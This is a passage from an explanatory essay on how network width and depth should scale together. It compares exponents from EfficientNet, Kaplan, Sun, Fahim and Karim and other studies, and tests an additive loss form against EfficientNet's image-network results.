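| Depth alone | 64 and 1 | 1.02 | 1.000 |
| Width alone | 1 and 8 | 1.13 | 1.016 |
| Equal factors | 4 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Width as depth to the power 0.52 | 7.6 and 2.9 | 0.48 | 0.137 |
| Optimum | 6.3 and 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.118 |

The exact proportions have little effect on performance near the optimum, which fits the results of Kaplan and colleagues and of Dollár and colleagues, but neglecting one dimension altogether makes performance much worse.

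Under the same condition, w^β has to stay proportional to d^α, so the best width grows as depth to the power α/β. If both exponents are 1, width and depth should grow in proportion, as Kaplan and colleagues recommended. EfficientNet's power of 0.52 would be right if the depth term fell about half as fast as the width term.

Using an exponent of 0.52 where 1 is correct slows the fall in loss but doesn't stop it. In the example, each further 64-fold increase in compute would eventually divide the loss above E by 2.9 instead of 4. With exponents near 1, a poor ratio of width to depth could therefore account for only a small part of the sharp flattening in EfficientNet's curve above B4, so most of it must have another cause.

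### Studies that favour depth or width

Other experiments give quite different powers. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 shapes of small transformers at twelve sizes from 0.3 million to 50 million parameters. They fitted the additive form as one of three descriptive formulas and found a width exponent of 0.49 and a depth exponent of 0.27, which implies that the best width grows as depth to the power 0.55. In another of their formulas, the best depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. This implies that width grows as parameters to the power 0.27, and therefore as depth to the power 0.59. Both powers relating width to depth are close to EfficientNet's.

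But the exponents from the additive fit are poorly determined. E ended up at zero, the lowest value the fit allowed, although some uncertainty about the next character of a text must always remain. The larger networks also trained on more text, and the formula has no term for data, so its exponents also reflect that effect. The formula was still useful for choosing a shape. When Sun and colleagues left one size out of the fit and used the formula to choose among the shapes they had trained at that size, the chosen shape's loss was on average only 0.0016 higher than the best. Reasonable shapes differed little in loss anyway; at 50 million parameters, several networks with 24 to 64 layers had validation losses between 0.964 and 0.968.

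Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, argued for width instead. They recommend that depth grow as computation to the power 0.12 and width as computation to the power 0.34, which makes width grow as depth to the power 2.8. Their evidence comes from 30 transformers with up to about 7 billion parameters:

| Size or width held fixed | Shape with the lower loss | Its loss | Deeper shape | Its loss |
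|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 512 | 16 layers | 3.435 | 24 layers | 3.468 |
| About 1 billion parameters | 24 layers, width 1,792 | 2.821 | 80 layers, width 1,024 | 2.978 |
| About 3 billion parameters | 40 layers, width 2,432 | 2.519 | 72 layers, width 1,792 | 2.681 |
| About 7 billion parameters | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 2.298 | 64 layers, width 2,816 | 2.417 |

The first row is the most surprising, because the deeper network is the shallower one with eight layers added. The additive form can't produce this rise in loss, since its depth term always falls as depth increases. Fahim and Karim attribute the rise to gradients that fade before they reach the early layers. But they trained every network with the same learning rate and only one random seed. Very deep networks may need different settings, as the early ResNets did, so the rise may come from the training recipe rather than from depth.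 A 32-layer network of the same width also did slightly better than the 24-layer one, with a loss of 3.441.

The comparisons at larger sizes show that very deep, narrow networks do badly, but they don't establish how fast width should grow. At 1 billion parameters, a 48-layer network came within 0.02 of the best loss. At 7 billion, the paper compares only two shapes, and it lists the deeper one at 6.38 billion parameters in some places and 7.08 billion in another. Fahim and Karim also advise never exceeding about 2.5·ln w layers, where w is the width. That limit is 19 layers for a width of 2,432, yet their best network at 3 billion parameters has that width and 40 layers.

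Their derivation of the recommended powers is wrong. It minimises a loss that depends on depth and width only through d·w², so any two shapes with the same number of parameters have the same loss, which gives no reason to prefer width. Putting their constants into their final formula gives a power of 0.28 for both depth and width, instead of the recommended 0.12 and 0.34.

The proposals differ widely:

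| Source | Networks | Width grows as depth to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and Le | EfficientNets | 0.52 |
| Sun and colleagues | Language models up to 50 million parameters | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language models up to 1.5 billion parameters | about 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Chinchilla models | about 1 |
| Levine and colleagues | Language models up to 600 million parameters | 1 at 18 layers, 4.4 at 80 |
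| Fahim and Karim | Language models up to 7 billion parameters | 2.8 |

Some of this spread may reflect a real change with size, since the powers are lowest for the smallest language models. But experimental choices clearly matter too. For a network of 50 million parameters, Levine and colleagues' curve gives a best depth of about 20 layers, while the best shape Sun and colleagues found had 40. The two groups used different text, vocabularies and attention layers. Sun and colleagues cite work by McLeish and colleagues, among others, as evidence that the training recipe matters as well as the shape. Because the loss changes little near the optimum, small errors in measuring it can greatly shift the apparent best shape.

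### Applying the additive form to image networks

Using these laws to explain EfficientNet is an analogy, because the researchers measured them on language transformers and the laws have no term for image resolution.

The explanations for the two terms apply only partly to convolutional networks. B0's last layer has 1,280 channels for 1,000 classes, enough for each class to have its own perpendicular direction. Crowding is more plausible in the early stages, which have as few as 16 channels. Averaging over similar layers fits what Veit and colleagues saw in ResNets, but a convolutional layer also enlarges the receptive field. If a larger receptive field is more valuable for larger images, the benefit of depth depends on resolution, which a sum of separate terms does not capture.

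Tan and Le's experiments on B0 allow a rough test. Suppose its error contains separate terms for depth, width and resolution, each with an exponent of 1. With the training recipe probably used for the enlarged networks, B0 had an error of 23.7%. Quadrupling the depth lowered the error by 2.7 points, which should be three quarters of the depth term, so the whole term would be 3.6 points. Doubling the width lowered the error by 2.6 points and doubling the resolution lowered it by 2.8. Each doubling should halve its term, so the width and resolution terms would be 5.2 and 5.6 points.

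The compound network multiplied B0's depth by 1.4, width by 1.2 and resolution by 1.3. Under the additive form, with the exponents found for language models, the three terms should have shrunk by 1.0, 0.9 and 1.3 points, or 3.2 in total. The total rises to about 3.5 if we include the extra depth from rounding up the number of blocks. The measured improvement was 4.8 points, so balanced growth worked better than predicted. Either the terms fall much faster in image networks, with exponents of around 3, or the three dimensions reinforce each other, as Tan and Le had argued.
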